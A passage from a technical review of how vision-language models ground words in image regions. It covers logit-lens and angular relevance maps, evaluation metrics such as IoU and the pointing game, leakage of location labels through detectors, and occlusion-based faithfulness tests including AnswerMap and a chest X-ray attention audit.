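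LatentLens also found that image tokens resemble words in context even before they pass through any layer of the language model. At that point, they were usually closest to text states from the model's middle layers, such as 8 or 16. The image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so its output may be more like a word the model has read in a sentence than a word on its own.

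The most informative results on grounding without boxes come from nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained. They kept the image encoder and the language model frozen and trained only a small network to connect the two, using pictures and captions. The training data contained no box coordinates, unlike LLaVA-1.5's. In nearly all of the models, between 60% and 85% of patches were interpretable at every layer tested. This held even with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text.

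Training on captions seems to have made the tokens resemble words. When the researchers instead trained the connecting network to answer questions about an object's position with only "top" or "bottom", the share of interpretable patches fell from 72% to 38%, and the remaining interpretable patches matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

### Making a cleaner map for one word

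Mapping the score for "dog" across the picture is simple, but the result is often untidy. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that words the model has already written can distort the map for a later word. If an answer mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" may also highlight the plate.

Their method, TAM, starts with the logit lens scores from the final layer, without the softmax, and sets negative values to zero. It then estimates the interference by averaging the maps of the earlier words, giving more weight to those most closely related to the current word:

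cleaned map = max(0, map for the word − s × interference map)

The scale s minimizes the sum of squared differences between the word's map and the interference map multiplied by s. Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 5 on the fork, 4 on the plate and 1 on the table, and the interference map has 1, 4 and 1. The best scale is (5 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (1 + 16 + 1), or about 1.22. Subtracting the scaled interference map leaves 3.78 on the fork and negative values on the plate and table, which are set to zero.

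Attend-and-segment, described in the previous section, also subtracts a map shared by other words, but it gives every word the same weight. TAM adds a filter that removes isolated bright spots. For each patch, it sorts the nine values in a three-by-three window and averages them, giving the median the most weight.

Li and colleagues scored the maps in two ways, using Qwen2-VL-2B and COCO photographs. For object words, they measured the overlap with human-drawn masks as a share of the total area that the map and mask cover. For words such as "the" and "is", which refer to nothing visible, they measured how much of the picture stayed unmarked. The combined score is high only if both are:

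| Map | Overlap for object words | Unmarked for words like "the" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.2% | 92.9% | 15.1% |
| Plain word scores | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| Word scores with interference removed | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| Word scores with the filter | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| TAM (both) | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

Removing interference mainly stops words like "the" from highlighting parts of the image. It does little for object words without the filter. Attention maps score badly because they mark very little. But the comparison doesn't include the localisation heads that Kang and colleagues selected, so it doesn't show that word scores beat the best attention maps.

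The subtraction involves no intervention on the model, although Li and colleagues describe it as estimated causal inference. They say their scores measure whether a map looks right to people, not whether it is faithful.

Another problem is that some image tokens have much longer vectors than others. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, address it with a measure called Angular Relevance. They divide the word's score by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

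relevance = score / (length of the word's row × length of the patch's state)

Take the dog patch from the earlier example and add a patch of sky with a much longer state:

| Measure for "dog" | Dog patch, state (1.5, 0.5) | Sky patch, state (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 8 |
| Probability after softmax | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Angular Relevance | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The sky patch has a higher score for "dog" than the dog patch does. The probability of "dog" is the same for both patches because the differences between word scores are the same. Of the three measures, only the angle makes the dog patch the better match.

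Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested the measure on RefCOCO, where each description refers to one object in a photograph. They turned each map into a mask, either with a simple cut-off or by giving a box drawn from the map to SAM2, a newer version of the segmentation model that attend-and-segment uses. The scores are the total area where the predicted and human-drawn masks overlap, divided by the total area that they cover. All the models in this table are unmodified:

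| Map | Model | With a cut-off | With SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 71.3% |
| Angular Relevance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.2% | 77.4% |
| Localisation heads | LLaVA-1.5-7B | not reported | 74.2% |
| Angular Relevance | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 75.1% |

Angular Relevance clearly improves on the logit lens. It also did so on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with 50 object categories, where it raised the overlap from 28.8% to 36.9%. It leads the localisation heads by less than one point here, and the heads did better on the longer descriptions of RefCOCOg's test images, with 68.1% against 66.4%. The two approaches are about equally good, but Angular Relevance doesn't require a search for heads.

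However, the method handles descriptions crudely. It averages the rows of the main words in a phrase, so "the dog beside the bench" and "the bench beside the dog" produce the same query. If the image comes before the phrase, as it usually does, the phrase can't affect the image tokens, so the two maps are identical.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got the paper's best results by training a model further with an extra loss, which pulls the tokens inside a human-drawn mask towards the word's row and pushes the others away. This raised the RefCOCO score with a cut-off from 66.2% to 73.4%, but the masks are location labels, so the gain isn't evidence of grounding without them.

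Even the results for unmodified models need some caution, because the researchers used RefCOCO's training masks to choose the cut-off. The original training of Qwen2.5-VL also almost certainly included boxes, since the model could already write a correct box for 90% of RefCOCO descriptions before any extra training.

### From a decoded word to an object in that place

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the words decoded from an image token as a description of what the model perceives in that patch. But decoding a token to "dog" shows only that its state matches the row for "dog" better than the rows for other words. The dog may be somewhere else in the picture, and the model may never use the information.

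The location is uncertain because the image encoder mixes information between patches, as the earlier comparison of crops with full images showed. A patch of sky can therefore contain information about a dog on the lawn.

Some patches even lose most of their own content. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that image encoders turn a few patches, mostly in plain background areas, into storage for information about the whole picture. These patches, called register tokens, have unusually long vectors. They form in the image encoder, unlike the visual attention sinks of the previous section, whose extreme values appear in the language model's second layer.

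In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to name the main object in a photograph from a single DINOv2 token. It was right 84.5% of the time with a register token, 85.6% with the token that summarises the whole image, and 73.3% with an ordinary patch from the centre. The last figure is high for one small patch, partly because the object is often in the centre, but mixing between patches probably contributes a good deal too.

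The position of a register token also has little to do with what it stores. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, seem to produce these tokens. By changing the activity of a small set of these neurons, they could move the register tokens to any patches they chose, or into an extra token outside the picture. So if a register token in the sky decodes to "dog", that is evidence that there is a dog somewhere in the photograph, but not that it is in the sky.

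Most readings fit their location. In LatentLens, 70% to 75% of the matching words named something visible in the marked area, while about 11% to 15% named something elsewhere in the picture. When Neo and colleagues replaced LLaVA's register tokens, about three per image, only 5.1% of the objects disappeared from its descriptions. Information about small objects therefore seems to be mostly local. Neighbouring patches that all decode to "dog" are good evidence of where the dog is, unlike a single background patch with the same reading.

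A word decoded from an image token may not affect what the model writes. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found background tokens that decoded to numbers, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, so the description apparently didn't depend on them. The numbers still appeared at the same positions afterwards, so they must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from other image tokens through attention. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they found affect a model's output.

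The image tokens' final-layer states can't affect the model's answer, because the model predicts words only from the text tokens' states at that layer, and no later layer reads the image tokens. TAM and Angular Relevance both use these image-token states to make their maps. The maps can still reflect information that the model used in earlier layers, but showing that requires an intervention.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki ran an ablation test on RefCOCO. They took the patches with the highest Angular Relevance, as many as the object covered, and replaced them with an average patch. The share of correctly located objects fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, but only to 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random patches. The patches with high Angular Relevance therefore mattered more than random ones, though the model still located most objects without them. The starting figure of 91.8% matches the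 score of the model they had trained on masks, whereas the unmodified model scored 90.05%, so the result probably doesn't apply to a model without such training.

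## Scoring a map against human annotation

Many of the scores quoted so far can't be compared, because they come from tests that measure different things. For example, a method can find a dog but draw a poor box around it, and only some tests count that as a success.

### Three measures and one example

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two areas, usually a predicted box and a box that a person drew:

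IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Tests usually accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes. The pointing game ignores the object's extent and checks only whether the map's highest point falls inside the human-drawn box. A third measure, attention correctness, is the sum of the map's values inside the box divided by the sum over the whole image.

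Suppose the predicted box for "dog" spans 0 to 40 in both directions, while the true box spans 20 to 60 horizontally and 0 to 40 vertically. The boxes share an area of 20 × 40 = 800. Each has an area of 1,600, so together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 800 = 2,400. The IoU is 800 / 2,400 ≈ 0.33, which is a failure. But if the map's peak is at (30, 20), it is inside the true box and counts as a hit in the pointing game. If the map is spread evenly over the predicted box, half of it is inside the true one.

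When two boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is (1 − d) / (1 + d). A shift of up to a third of the width still passes a threshold of 0.5, but passing at 0.9 requires a shift of no more than about 5%. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (Ma, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that writes box coordinates as text, on Ref-L4, a set of long descriptions. Its accuracy was 88.5% at 0.5 and 55.8% at 0.9. Among the specialised models that Ma compared, the one with the highest accuracy at 0.5 had the lowest at 0.9. Accuracy also falls faster as the threshold rises when a question asks for several objects at once, according to *Spatial Preference Rewarding for MLLMs Spatial Understanding* (2025).

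The pointing game also has problems. For methods that choose a box, researchers usually test the centre of the box instead of a map's peak. In the example, the centre is at (20, 20), on the edge of the true box. A true box around a dog also contains some grass, so a peak on the grass between the dog's legs counts as a hit. *GroundingPI* (2026) uses a stricter test. SAM first turns each true box into an outline of the object, and the point has to fall inside the outline.

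*Multi-level Multimodal Common Semantic Space for Image-Phrase Grounding* (Akbari, Karaman and colleagues, 2019) reports two of these measures. For vehicles, one version of its model beat an earlier method in the pointing game, 78.1% to 64.5%, so its peaks were better placed. But a smaller share of its map fell inside the box, 55.4% compared with 61.5% for the earlier method.

The difference is much larger for ALBEF, the image-text model that He and colleagues trained further. *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (Yang, Kafle and colleagues, 2023) reports that ALBEF's Grad-CAM maps score 79.1% in the pointing game on Flickr30k Entities. When Sanchez turned ALBEF's maps into boxes in *Read, look and detect* (2023), only 36.9% reached an IoU of 0.5 on the same dataset. Sanchez had trained the model a little further, but most of the difference probably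 comes from the change of measure, because the maps tend to mark only an object's most distinctive part.

### The photographs and phrases

Flickr30k Entities takes its phrases from captions, so they name whatever the caption writers mentioned. The usual test set has 14,481 phrases for 1,000 photographs, and about 39% of the phrases refer to people. A method that is good at finding people therefore does well overall even if it never finds a musical instrument, since instruments make up only about 1% of the phrases.

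ReferItGame comes from a game in which one player describes a marked part of a photograph and the other tries to find it. The descriptions are short, and many are a single word such as "sky" or a colour. One common test split has 65,193 descriptions.

The three RefCOCO sets use photographs from COCO. *CoT Referring* (2025) distinguishes their descriptions from captions because each description refers to a single target object. The target may be one of several dogs, so recognising a dog isn't enough to identify it. RefCOCO+ excludes location words such as "left" and "right", which leaves appearance as the main clue. All the targets in its test A are people, while test B has a broader range of targets. RefCOCOg has longer descriptions.

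### What a score has to beat

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method can do well without looking at the phrase or even the picture. Akbari and colleagues compared one of their models with a random point and with the centre of the image:

| Pointing game | Random point | Centre | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 11.2% | 20.6% | 55.2% |
| ReferItGame | 24.3% | 30.4% | 61.9% |
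| Flickr30k Entities | 27.2% | 49.2% | 67.6% |

The model scores highest on Flickr30k Entities but improves least over the centre point there. Its net gain is 36% of the phrases that the centre point misses, compared with 44% on Visual Genome and 45% on ReferItGame. Three older methods in the same comparison, all of which learned from data, scored 29.0%, 42.4% and 49.1% on Flickr30k Entities, and none beat the centre point.

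For IoU, the equivalent control is a fixed box. *Phrase Localization Without Paired Training Examples* (Wang and Specia, 2019) used the whole image, which counts as correct whenever the object fills at least half of it. This scored 14.6% on ReferItGame, while the version of GroundeR trained without boxes scored 10.7%. A central box of typical size would be harder to beat on photographs of smaller objects.

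A fixed guess doesn't catch every kind of luck, so a thorough test would add controls that reuse the model's own maps:

- Shifted boxes: move the human-drawn box elsewhere in the same photograph and score the map again. A broad map or a large box will still produce many hits.
- Shuffled images: score the map for "dog" in one photograph against the dog's box in another. Any success comes from where dogs usually appear.
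- Swapped phrases: score the map for "bench" against the dog's box. A map that marks the most prominent object whatever the word is would pass the other two controls but fail this one.

### Where location labels enter

A method trained without phrase boxes can still get location labels through a detector, a segmentation model, the base model's training, or annotated examples that researchers use to choose settings.

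*LaMER* (Chang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains on photographs and descriptions without the boxes paired with the descriptions. But its candidate regions come from YOLO11x, an object detector, which rates 169 grid cells by how likely they are to contain an object. LaMER keeps the 17 highest-rated cells, compares each with the description, and outputs the detector's box for the closest match. All the coordinates in its answers therefore come from a network that learned from boxes. *Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension* (Xu, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) relies on an older YOLO detector in the same way.

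A detector can contribute more than the captions do. Without using any image-text pairs, Wang and Specia ran ready-made detectors, compared each phrase with the names of the detected objects using word vectors learned from text, and returned the best match. This located 50.5% of phrases on Flickr30k Entities, compared with 38.7% for the best caption-trained method they cite.

Their results also help to explain why the early methods did so badly on clothing and body parts. With a detector that covered 80 categories, they located 10% of clothing and 2% of body parts. Adding a detector with 545 categories raised these figures to 38% and 21%. So the early methods struggled partly because their detectors lacked names for these objects, and not only because the objects are small and co-occur with people.

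The choice of detector matters even when the names aren't used. Yang and colleagues tested VMRM, a 2021 method that learns from captions, with boxes from two detectors. Changing only the detector raised VMRM's accuracy on RefCOCO+ test A from 30.0% to 46.6%.

*Exploring Phrase Grounding without Training* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2020) describes its system as completely unsupervised, but acknowledges that the detector and other ready-made components may have learned from labels. The description is accurate for the step that links phrases to boxes, but misleading for the system as a whole.

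Segmentation models such as SAM raise the same problem, because they were trained on masks. The survey *Multimodal Referring Segmentation* (2025) lists PPT, a method that connects CLIP to SAM, under "text-only supervision", but only the part between the two models learns from text alone.

Choosing settings with annotated images is a smaller leak, since a cut-off is one number and can't encode where dogs are. But it can still raise a score considerably, because the cut-off determines the size of every box. Sanchez's method avoids this by fitting two bell curves to the values in each map, one for the object and one for the background, and putting the cut-off where they cross. When the curves overlap too much, the method uses a fixed rule instead.

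The table below shows where location labels entered the main methods:

| Method | Source of location labels |
|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues | None known |
| ALBEF with Grad-CAM | None known |
| Sanchez | None known |
| MATN and the best version of GroundeR | Image network trained on PASCAL boxes |
| *Align2Ground* | Detector trained on Visual Genome boxes |
| *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* | The same kind of detector, and 1,000 annotated images to decide when to stop training |
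| Wang and Specia | Several detectors |
| Chang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues | Detector that supplies the final box |
| Attend-and-segment | SAM, and box data among LLaVA-1.5's training sources |
| Localisation heads | Probably the base model's training, and masks used to settle on three heads |
| Angular Relevance | Probably the base model's training, masks used to set the cut-off, and SAM2 in one version |

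The text can also carry some of the information in a location label. Someone who writes "the dog on the left" for RefCOCO is trying to distinguish one particular dog from the others. A model trained on that description never gets the box, but the description specifies one object far more precisely than an ordinary caption would. *LIHE* (2025) tested how much this kind of text helps by replacing human descriptions with ones written by a VLM. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 9 percentage points on gRefCOCO, a harder variant of RefCOCO.

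### How far apart the scores are

Grouping the strongest results by their use of location labels gives this comparison:

| Test | No known location labels | Text pairs plus a detector | Trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k Entities, pointing game | 84.1% (He and colleagues) | 81.1% (VMRM) | 86.6% (Yang and colleagues) |
| Flickr30k Entities, IoU of 0.5 | 47.5% (Sanchez) | 61.4% (*MAF*) | 74.9% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
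| RefCOCO sets, IoU of 0.5 | – | about 70% (Chang and colleagues) | 89.2% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |

Box training leads by only 2.5 points in the pointing game. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both methods start from ALBEF. Yang and colleagues trained the model directly to place its maps inside human-drawn regions, while He and colleagues used paraphrases to make the maps more consistent.

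At an IoU of 0.5, the gap between the first and last columns grows to 27 points. Captions seem to teach a model an object's location much better than its boundaries. Sanchez's experiment supports this. It raised the score from 36.9% to 47.5% by using ALBEF's maps only to pick starting patches, then adding patches with similar features in DINO, an image encoder trained without labels. That improved the boxes without any new information about the words. But only part of the 27-point gap is due to training on boxes, because it also reflects three years of progress and a much larger model.

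The most recent results, in the last row, are from LaMER (October 2026), which scores 77.7% on RefCOCO, 62.8% on RefCOCO+ and 69.5% on RefCOCOg. The average is about 70% when weighted by the sizes of the official test sets. Ma measured 89.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B on those test sets combined, or 90.0% after asking the model to look again at a crop around its first answer. Qwen3-VL-8B almost certainly learned from boxes, since it can write their coordinates. LaMER is about 19 points behind Qwen3-VL-8B's first answers, but this gap is approximate because it is unclear from LaMER's headline figures which part of each dataset they cover. LaMER also takes its boxes from a detector, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between having location labels and having none.

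LaMER's scores fall by 15 points from RefCOCO to RefCOCO+. The two sets are mostly similar except that RefCOCO+ bans location words, so LaMER probably relies a good deal on phrases like "on the left" in RefCOCO. It still has more difficulty telling similar objects apart by appearance.

Progress over time is difficult to attribute to better ways of matching words to regions, because detectors and word vectors improved over the same period. On Flickr30k Entities at an IoU of 0.5, scores for methods trained without phrase boxes rose from 28.9% for GroundeR to 36.9% for Yeh and colleagues, 51.7% for *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* and 61.4% for *MAF*. LaMER beats two recent competitors by up to 16.5 and 14.5 points, but it also adds four pretrained image encoders, one of which was trained to predict masks. A fair test of a new matching method would keep the detector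 and encoders fixed.

Detectors help with some categories more than others, which a single overall score doesn't show. In the pointing game, VMRM with its detector found 88.0% of people, compared with 80.1% for unmodified ALBEF, which has no detector. But ALBEF did better on clothing (85.5% against 79.8%) and body parts (63.3% against 55.1%).

### Words without a region

All these tests score phrases that refer to things, usually a noun with its modifiers. In "two dogs are not chasing the ball", a person could draw boxes around the dogs and the ball, but not around "two", "not" or "chasing". Words like "peaceful" and "because" can't be boxed either. A model could get a perfect score on the dogs and the ball without having learned what any of the other words mean.

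Checking only the final box tests relations indirectly. For "the black chair with a white carry bag on it", an example from Xu and colleagues, the correct answer is a box around the chair, but "on" describes how the chair and bag are arranged, which neither object shows by itself. Most methods trained without phrase boxes compare the whole sentence with one candidate at a time. Xu and colleagues also build a vector for every pair of candidates from their appearance, distance, direction, relative size and overlap, which gives the model a way to represent "on". But if the photograph contains only one black chair, a model can choose the correct box without using the bag. A better test would use two black chairs and move the bag from one to the other.

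A method can also ignore number words and still be scored as correct. When a phrase refers to several people, evaluators often merge their boxes into one. If three men, each 20 units wide, stand side by side, the merged box is 60 units wide. A box around only two of them has an IoU of 40/60, or 0.67, and counts as correct for "three men". Sanchez describes the opposite problem, where a method that produces one box per word can't mark each person separately for the word "people".

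Negation and absence are harder still, because the correct answer may be that there is nothing to mark. The pointing game always takes the highest point of the map, even if every value is close to zero, so a model gets no credit for returning a nearly empty map. Akbari and colleagues removed softmax from their attention maps partly so that their model could return such a map for a phrase unrelated to the picture. Removing softmax also raised accuracy on phrases that do match, from 47.2% to 62.7% in one version.

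gRefCOCO covers some of this ground, with descriptions that can fit several objects or none. *LIHE*'s scores there are much lower than LaMER's on the ordinary RefCOCO sets. Trained on machine-written descriptions, *LIHE* reached 32.3% on the validation images and 25.9% and 27.9% on the two test sets. Even with the 7 to 9 points that human text adds, it stayed at about 41% or below. The methods differ, so the drop isn't a measure of how much harder the task is, but it does suggest that success with one clearly described object doesn't carry over easily.

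Gaps in the annotation can also make a score look more complete than it is. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a photograph supports a statement and points to the evidence. Flickr30k Entities had a matching annotation for 86.9% of the cases where the photograph supported the statement, but for only 77.3% of the contradictions, which often involve an absent object or a wrong attribute, such as a blue coat that the statement calls red. The system's top box was correct in 83.7% of the matched cases, which exclude the 17.9% of cases with no matching annotation.

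A few measures do include words that refer to nothing visible. Li and colleagues rewarded maps that stay blank for "the" and "is". That works for grammatical words, but not for "chasing", which depends on the picture. Annotators could reasonably draw a box around the dogs' legs, the whole dogs, or the dogs and the ball. For such a word, it is more informative to hide parts of the image and check whether the model still writes "chasing" than to compare the word's map with any one of those boxes.

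## Testing whether the highlighted region drives the answer

To test whether an answer depends on the region a map highlights, researchers change the attention weights or the image and check whether the answer changes. The debate began with attention weights in text-only models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that run an LSTM over a document and average the resulting word vectors using attention weights. One classifier gave a film review a 1% chance of being positive and put much of its attention on "waste", from "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then searched for very different weights that would produce the same output, and found a set that focused on "was" and still gave a prediction of 1%.

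"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention weights explain a model's output, very different weights should change that output. The weights should also agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, so the two put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler model without an LSTM, the correlation was about 0.65.

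They suspect the LSTM is responsible because it mixes information between words. Suppose the vectors for "waste" and "was" both contain the review's negative tone, and each has a score of −5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a total of −5, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Image encoders mix information between patches in much the same way, so the same problem can arise in a VLM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each document, rather than taking them from a trained model. They also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false, since attention may provide one explanation among several.

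They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the score for telling hockey posts from baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so that dataset can't be used to settle the dispute. They then succeeded in training whole models to give the same outputs as the original while attending to different words, although the attention usually moved less than it had when Jain and Wallace set it by hand.

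Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On one of the two medical datasets, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

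Attention weights aren't arbitrary, but they may not show what caused a particular output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that if the goal is to know how much each input mattered, researchers should use methods designed to measure that. For images, the most direct method is to change the picture and see whether the output changes.

### Hiding a region and showing it alone

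Take a photograph with one dog on the left and another on the right, and ask a model "Is there a dog?" A model that recognises dogs reliably would answer as follows:

| What the model gets | Answer |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | Yes |
| The left dog hidden | Yes |
| The right dog hidden | Yes |
| Both dogs hidden | No |
| Only the left dog | Yes |
| Only the right dog | Yes |
| Only the lawn | No |

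Hiding either dog leaves the answer at "yes", so neither is necessary, though each is sufficient by itself. Occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records the change in the answer, would give both dogs a score near zero. A map that marks only the left dog would also fail a test that hides the marked region, even if the model had relied on that dog.

*ActGaze* (2026), which studies robot control by changing images, makes the same point in general terms. Other regions can compensate for a missing one, so a region's relevance depends on what else is in view. It also depends on the question. If an image shows two dogs and the question is "How many dogs are there?", answering requires seeing both.

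Hiding several regions at once can show that the dogs matter to the answer. Suppose we hide each dog with a probability of one half, independently of the other. When the left dog is visible, the answer is always "yes". When it is hidden, the answer is "yes" only half the time, so the left dog gets an importance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. RISE, an established method, averages over random masks in this way, but it is slow. *AnswerMap* (2026) gives a figure of 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the model for each map.

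Hiding a large enough part of any picture will change some answers, so the test needs a control that hides a random region of the same size. Suppose a map marks 8 of 64 cells. Eight randomly chosen cells will include at least one marked cell about 68% of the time, so the control also removes some of the evidence. Excluding the marked cells avoids this but makes it easier for the map to outperform the control. The control should also match the shape of the marked region, since scattered cells are a weaker control than a solid block.

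The fill can also affect the result. Flat grey rectangles are rare in ordinary photographs, so the model may react to the rectangle itself. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that grey patches attract heads that respond to contrast, so it also uses inpainting, which fills the gap with texture from the surrounding image. A grey patch cut exactly to the dog's outline would still show the shape of a dog. Blur avoids the sharp edge but keeps the colours, and may leave a large dog recognisable. If different fills give similar results, the missing content is probably responsible for the change.

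### How AnswerMap builds a map from questions

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, tests sufficiency instead of necessity. It cuts the picture into K rows and K columns and shows the model each strip by itself, with a yes-or-no question about whether the strip contains what the query refers to. A softmax over the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gives the probability p of a "yes".

The value of each cell in the map is the product of the probabilities for its row and column:

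value of cell (i, j) = p(row i) × p(column j)

Here is an invented example with one dog on the left and three strips in each direction:

| | Left column, p = 0.8 | Middle column, p = 0.2 | Right column, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, p = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middle row, p = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Bottom row, p = 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The brightest cell is where the two strips with the highest confidence cross. An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion (one for each cell and one for the full picture). The method needs only the probabilities of the two answers, so the researchers could also use it on GPT-6-sol, a closed model, through its API.

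*AnswerMap* handles the picture with two dogs better than occlusion does, because a strip with either dog gets a "yes". But if the dogs are in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners where their rows and columns cross, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The model also can't recognise what very thin strips contain, so to get finer detail, the researchers multiply maps made with different numbers of strips. Combining a map made with three strips in each direction and one made with five also takes 16 runs, and the strip boundaries together divide each side of the picture into seven parts.

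Every strip comes with the same question and no indication of where it belongs, so only its content can change the model's answer. *AnswerMap* says this guarantees that the map depends on the image. It does, but the model could still have originally answered "dog" from the wording of the question alone, and then recognised the dog when shown a strip. *AnswerMap* therefore needs a separate test to connect its map to the original answer.

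### What AnswerMap's two tests measure

In the agreement test, the model points to the object, and the researchers check whether the map has a high value there. AUC is the probability that the cell containing the model's point has a higher map value than a random cell, so chance is 0.5.

In the deletion test, they cover the map's eight highest cells out of 64 with grey and ask the question again. They count how many previously correct answers change. TextVQA asks about text in photographs, and GQA asks about objects and how they relate. The main results are for Qwen3-VL-4B:

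| Map | Agreement with the model's point (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, eight strips each way | 0.82 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

*AnswerMap*'s AUC rises to 0.85 with three and five strips. Its deletion results hardly depend on what fills the deleted region, since blur changed 54.0% of the TextVQA answers.

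The agreement test is limited evidence of faithfulness. Qwen3-VL-4B's point falls inside the human-drawn box for 94.5% of these descriptions, so agreeing with the model is nearly the same as agreeing with a person. A map that marked the described object would pass even if the model had not used that object to answer a question.

The figure of 0.38 also understates how well attention can do. It comes from the layer the researchers selected as the best, but the last layer scored 0.46, so they must have selected the best layer by a different criterion. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.63. The researchers attribute the low scores to attention sinks, which are patches that attract attention whatever the word is.

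The deletion test provides better evidence. Deleting the regions highlighted by Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention changes about twice as many TextVQA answers as deleting those highlighted by plain attention, which fits the earlier argument that gradients filter out sinks. Plain attention still does better than chance on TextVQA, though not on GQA. The researchers conclude that attention fails both tests, but "weak guide" would be a more accurate description of its performance on TextVQA.

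*AnswerMap*'s lead over occlusion almost disappears in the three other models tested. On TextVQA, *AnswerMap* and occlusion changed 51.1% and 50.3% of answers, respectively, in Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% and 45.0% in a 30-billion-parameter version, and 50.4% and 50.0% in InternVL3.5-8B. *AnswerMap*'s main advantage in this test is therefore that it needs less computation.

Even with *AnswerMap*, nearly half the TextVQA answers and over three-quarters of the GQA answers stayed the same. The eight cells may have missed some of the evidence, the same information may have appeared elsewhere, or the model may have guessed the answer from the question. The deletion test doesn't show which of these happened.

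### Using the map to produce an answer

The researchers also calculate answers directly from the map, using fixed rules that they call read-outs.

One way to get a single point from the map is to subtract its lowest value from every cell, then average the cells' positions, weighted by the resulting values. For Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM that often fails to write usable coordinates, this method found the described object 57.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the model's own pointing. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it did much worse than pointing (67.5% against 94.5%). In a photograph with two dogs, the average would probably fall in the space between them.

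Another read-out uses the map's highest value to estimate how strongly the image supports a claim. On POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present in an image, the model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of these answers were wrong. When a correct "yes" was paired at random with a wrong one, the correct one had the higher maximum about 83% of the time.

Deleting the region the map highlighted changed 41.0% of the true "yes" answers and 69.5% of the false ones, while random deletion changed 1.4% and 11.2%. So false answers often depend on part of the picture too. For example, a street can lead a model to report a hydrant that isn't there.

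The third read-out crops the map's brightest region and gives it to the model along with the full picture. On 500 TextVQA questions, this raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four questions. The researchers report that the crop corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, but it also made some right answers wrong. A random crop corrected 38% of the wrong answers but made more right answers wrong, and accuracy fell to 89.0%.

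### The audit of chest X-ray models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention maps on chest X-rays, where a doctor might use one to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. They asked yes-or-no questions about medical findings, covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded the effect on the model's preference for its answer:

effect of a patch = preference with the full image − preference with the patch hidden

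One test divided the image into 256 patches for most models and calculated the rank correlation between each patch's attention weight and its effect on the answer. If the patches with the most attention also affected the answer most, the correlation would be close to 1.

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Share of the effect inside the radiologist's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 14.8% |
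| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.5% |

The negative correlations are clearly below zero but very small. Attention is nearly useless here for finding the patches that matter, though it doesn't reliably point to the wrong ones. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.061.

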